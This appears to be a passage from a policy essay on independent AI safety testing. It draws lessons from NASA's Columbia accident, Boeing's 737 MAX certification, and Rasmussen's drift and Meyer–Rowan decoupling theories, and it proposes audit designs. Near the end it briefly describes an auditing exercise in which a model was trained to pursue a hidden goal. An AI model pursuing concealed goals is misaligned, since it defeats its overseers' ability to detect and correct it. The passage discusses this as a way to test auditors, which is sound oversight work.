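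In 1990 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and called for central funding of safety work. NASA had still not introduced central funding when the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003.

The offices also lost expertise. In 1996 NASA began moving shuttle operations to a single contractor, which eliminated tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. An advisory panel reviewed the plan that year and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was using its past successes to justify greater risks.

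The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA safety staff often accepted serious risks without analysis to support the decision, although officials had told the board at the start of the investigation that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". During Columbia's last flight, the team of engineers that studied the foam strike had the right expertise but little direct contact with the managers running the mission.

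On the four tests, NASA's safety offices had a mandate, but they had lost capacity and had too little independence and too little effect on decisions. The board listed an "informal chain of command" among the organizational causes of the accident. The American AI testing center is similar in some ways, including its small budget and its informal reporting line to the White House.

*Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, traces NASA's budget squeeze partly to the loss of a competitor. After the space race with the Soviet Union ended, NASA could no longer persuade politicians to increase its budget, but it kept its ambitious plans. The shuttle program's purchasing power fell by 40% in a decade, while managers tried to meet what the board called an artificial deadline for delivering a part of the space station.

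The same logic could apply to AI testing, since rivalry with China gives Congress a reason to fund it. But a national race doesn't guarantee safety. The Apollo 1 fire happened while NASA was racing the Soviet Union to the moon.

### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Competition is easier to see in the history of the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but when American Airlines decided in July 2011 to buy the A320neo, Boeing chose the quicker option of putting new engines on the 737.

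The larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who represented the FAA while working for the company. In its September 2020 final report on the 737 MAX crashes, the House Transportation Committee blamed this conflict of interest and the pressure to compete with Airbus, among other causes. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

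The committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the new software. Airlines would save money if pilots who already flew the 737 didn't need simulator training for the MAX, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots did need it. An important change to the controls could have led the FAA to require that training.

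Some inquiries condemned delegation, but a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective overall. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades before the A320neo existed, partly because it lacked the staff to check everything itself, so competition from Airbus can't explain why the system had that weakness.

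Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a strong reason to exploit the weakness, since without the A320neo it would have had much less need to hurry or to avoid new training. But Airbus faced the same rivalry and had no comparable crashes with its new jet, so competition alone wasn't enough to cause the disaster. Airbus had also moved first, and Boeing's response fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a capable competitor in second place may take the larger risk.

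Most AI companies face less government oversight than Boeing did under the FAA. Their own employees test the models, and usually no government agency has to approve the result. Aviation also has detailed standards for what a manufacturer must show before selling an aircraft, so investigators could compare Boeing's work with them. After an AI accident, investigators might struggle even to establish which tests the developer should have run.

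### Drift and decoupling

In a 1997 paper on risk management, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how an organization can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a large risk. He described people at work as moving within three boundaries. Past the first, the organization spends so much that it fails economically. Past the second, people have more work than they can keep up with. Past the third, the work is no longer safe.

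Managers push people away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and people avoid the second by looking for easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to move them toward the third. People usually notice when a test is slow or a shift is long, but they often can't see how close they are to an accident, especially when several safeguards protect them. If someone skips one check and the others still work, nothing happens, and the shortcut becomes normal.

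Rasmussen's account fits NASA's experience with foam well. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to see it as acceptable. Rasmussen's account implies that an AI company would shorten its tests a little at a time and treat each uneventful release as evidence that the previous cut was safe. OpenAI's reported cuts in testing time are consistent with this, although automation explains part of them.

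In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how an organization's daily work can separate from its formal structure, which they called decoupling. They argued that organizations adopt offices and procedures partly because outsiders expect them. A school or hospital with the right departments looks legitimate and finds it easier to attract money and support. But the official procedures may interfere with the work, so staff do it differently and managers avoid looking too closely.

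Under Gujarat's old audit system, factories filed reports and auditors held certificates, but the regulator gave most reports only a cursory review because it didn't trust them. NASA's description of its safety culture was also very different from what the investigators found. According to a SpaceRef article on the lessons of Columbia, if leaders preach safety as "organizational bumper stickers" but constantly stress schedules and savings, workers soon learn that schedules and savings matter more.

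The two theories suggest different remedies. If a safety function has drifted, it once worked, and managers may be able to restore it by measuring how practice has changed. If an organization created it mainly for appearances, it may have no earlier standard to return to. In both cases, someone has to observe the work, because the official documents may not have changed.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment doesn't fit either theory well. A company that had decoupled its policy from its practice could have kept the promise on its website and ignored it. Anthropic rewrote the promise and published its reasons, which made the weakening easy to see. It could do this because it had set the policy itself. As laws make safety documents harder to abandon, some companies may keep the document and weaken the work it describes.

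Theories like these can explain almost any accident in hindsight. Investigators look for shortcuts after a disaster and nearly always find some, but organizations that never have a disaster take shortcuts too. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, while its safety offices depended on the programs they oversaw. The Columbia accident board partly addressed this problem by comparing NASA with organizations that had managed high risks successfully, such as the Navy's submarine program. Even so, the accident reports are much better evidence of how a safety office can fail than of how often one will.

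### Designs that kept checks honest

The evidence is strongest for changes that removed the reward for a false result or made cheating harder. Each could be adapted for AI, although most of these adaptations are untested.

| Design | Evidence from elsewhere | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies don't choose or directly pay their auditors | Part of the package that worked in Gujarat | A public body assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund |
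| A second team repeats a random sample of tests | Part of the same package | Another evaluator repeats some tests on the same version of the model |
| The test leaves little room for manipulation | Competition barely affected newer cars in New York | Published minimums for testing time, tools and extra training of the model |
| Poor safety costs the company money | A weaker link between earnings targets and injuries | Liability, or loss of government contracts |
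| Safety staff have their own budget and can stop a launch | Recommended after Columbia, but not tested in an experiment | An independent body must approve the most dangerous models |

The last design goes furthest beyond current AI practice. In 2002, a task force on the shuttle proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for a launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The Columbia board didn't consider the idea perfect but agreed that an independent office should be able to stop a flight. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by Warwick, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

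Repeating tests is harder when nobody knows the right answer, but it can still be informative. Suppose one team finds 20 dangerous behaviors in a model, and a second team, working separately, finds 15, including half of the first team's 20. If the second team was equally good at finding the behaviors the first team missed, its 15 are about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. More would remain if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of problem.

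Another way to check auditors is to hide a known problem and see whether they find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate. Three of them discovered the goal. A regulator could use similar exercises to compare auditors before assigning them to real models, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

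The accord covers only six companies, far too few to repeat the Gujarat trial by placing half of them in a new system. But those companies run thousands of tests, and a regulator could choose at random which tests a second team repeats. Within a few releases, the regulator would know whether the companies' own results were systematically more reassuring than the second team's.
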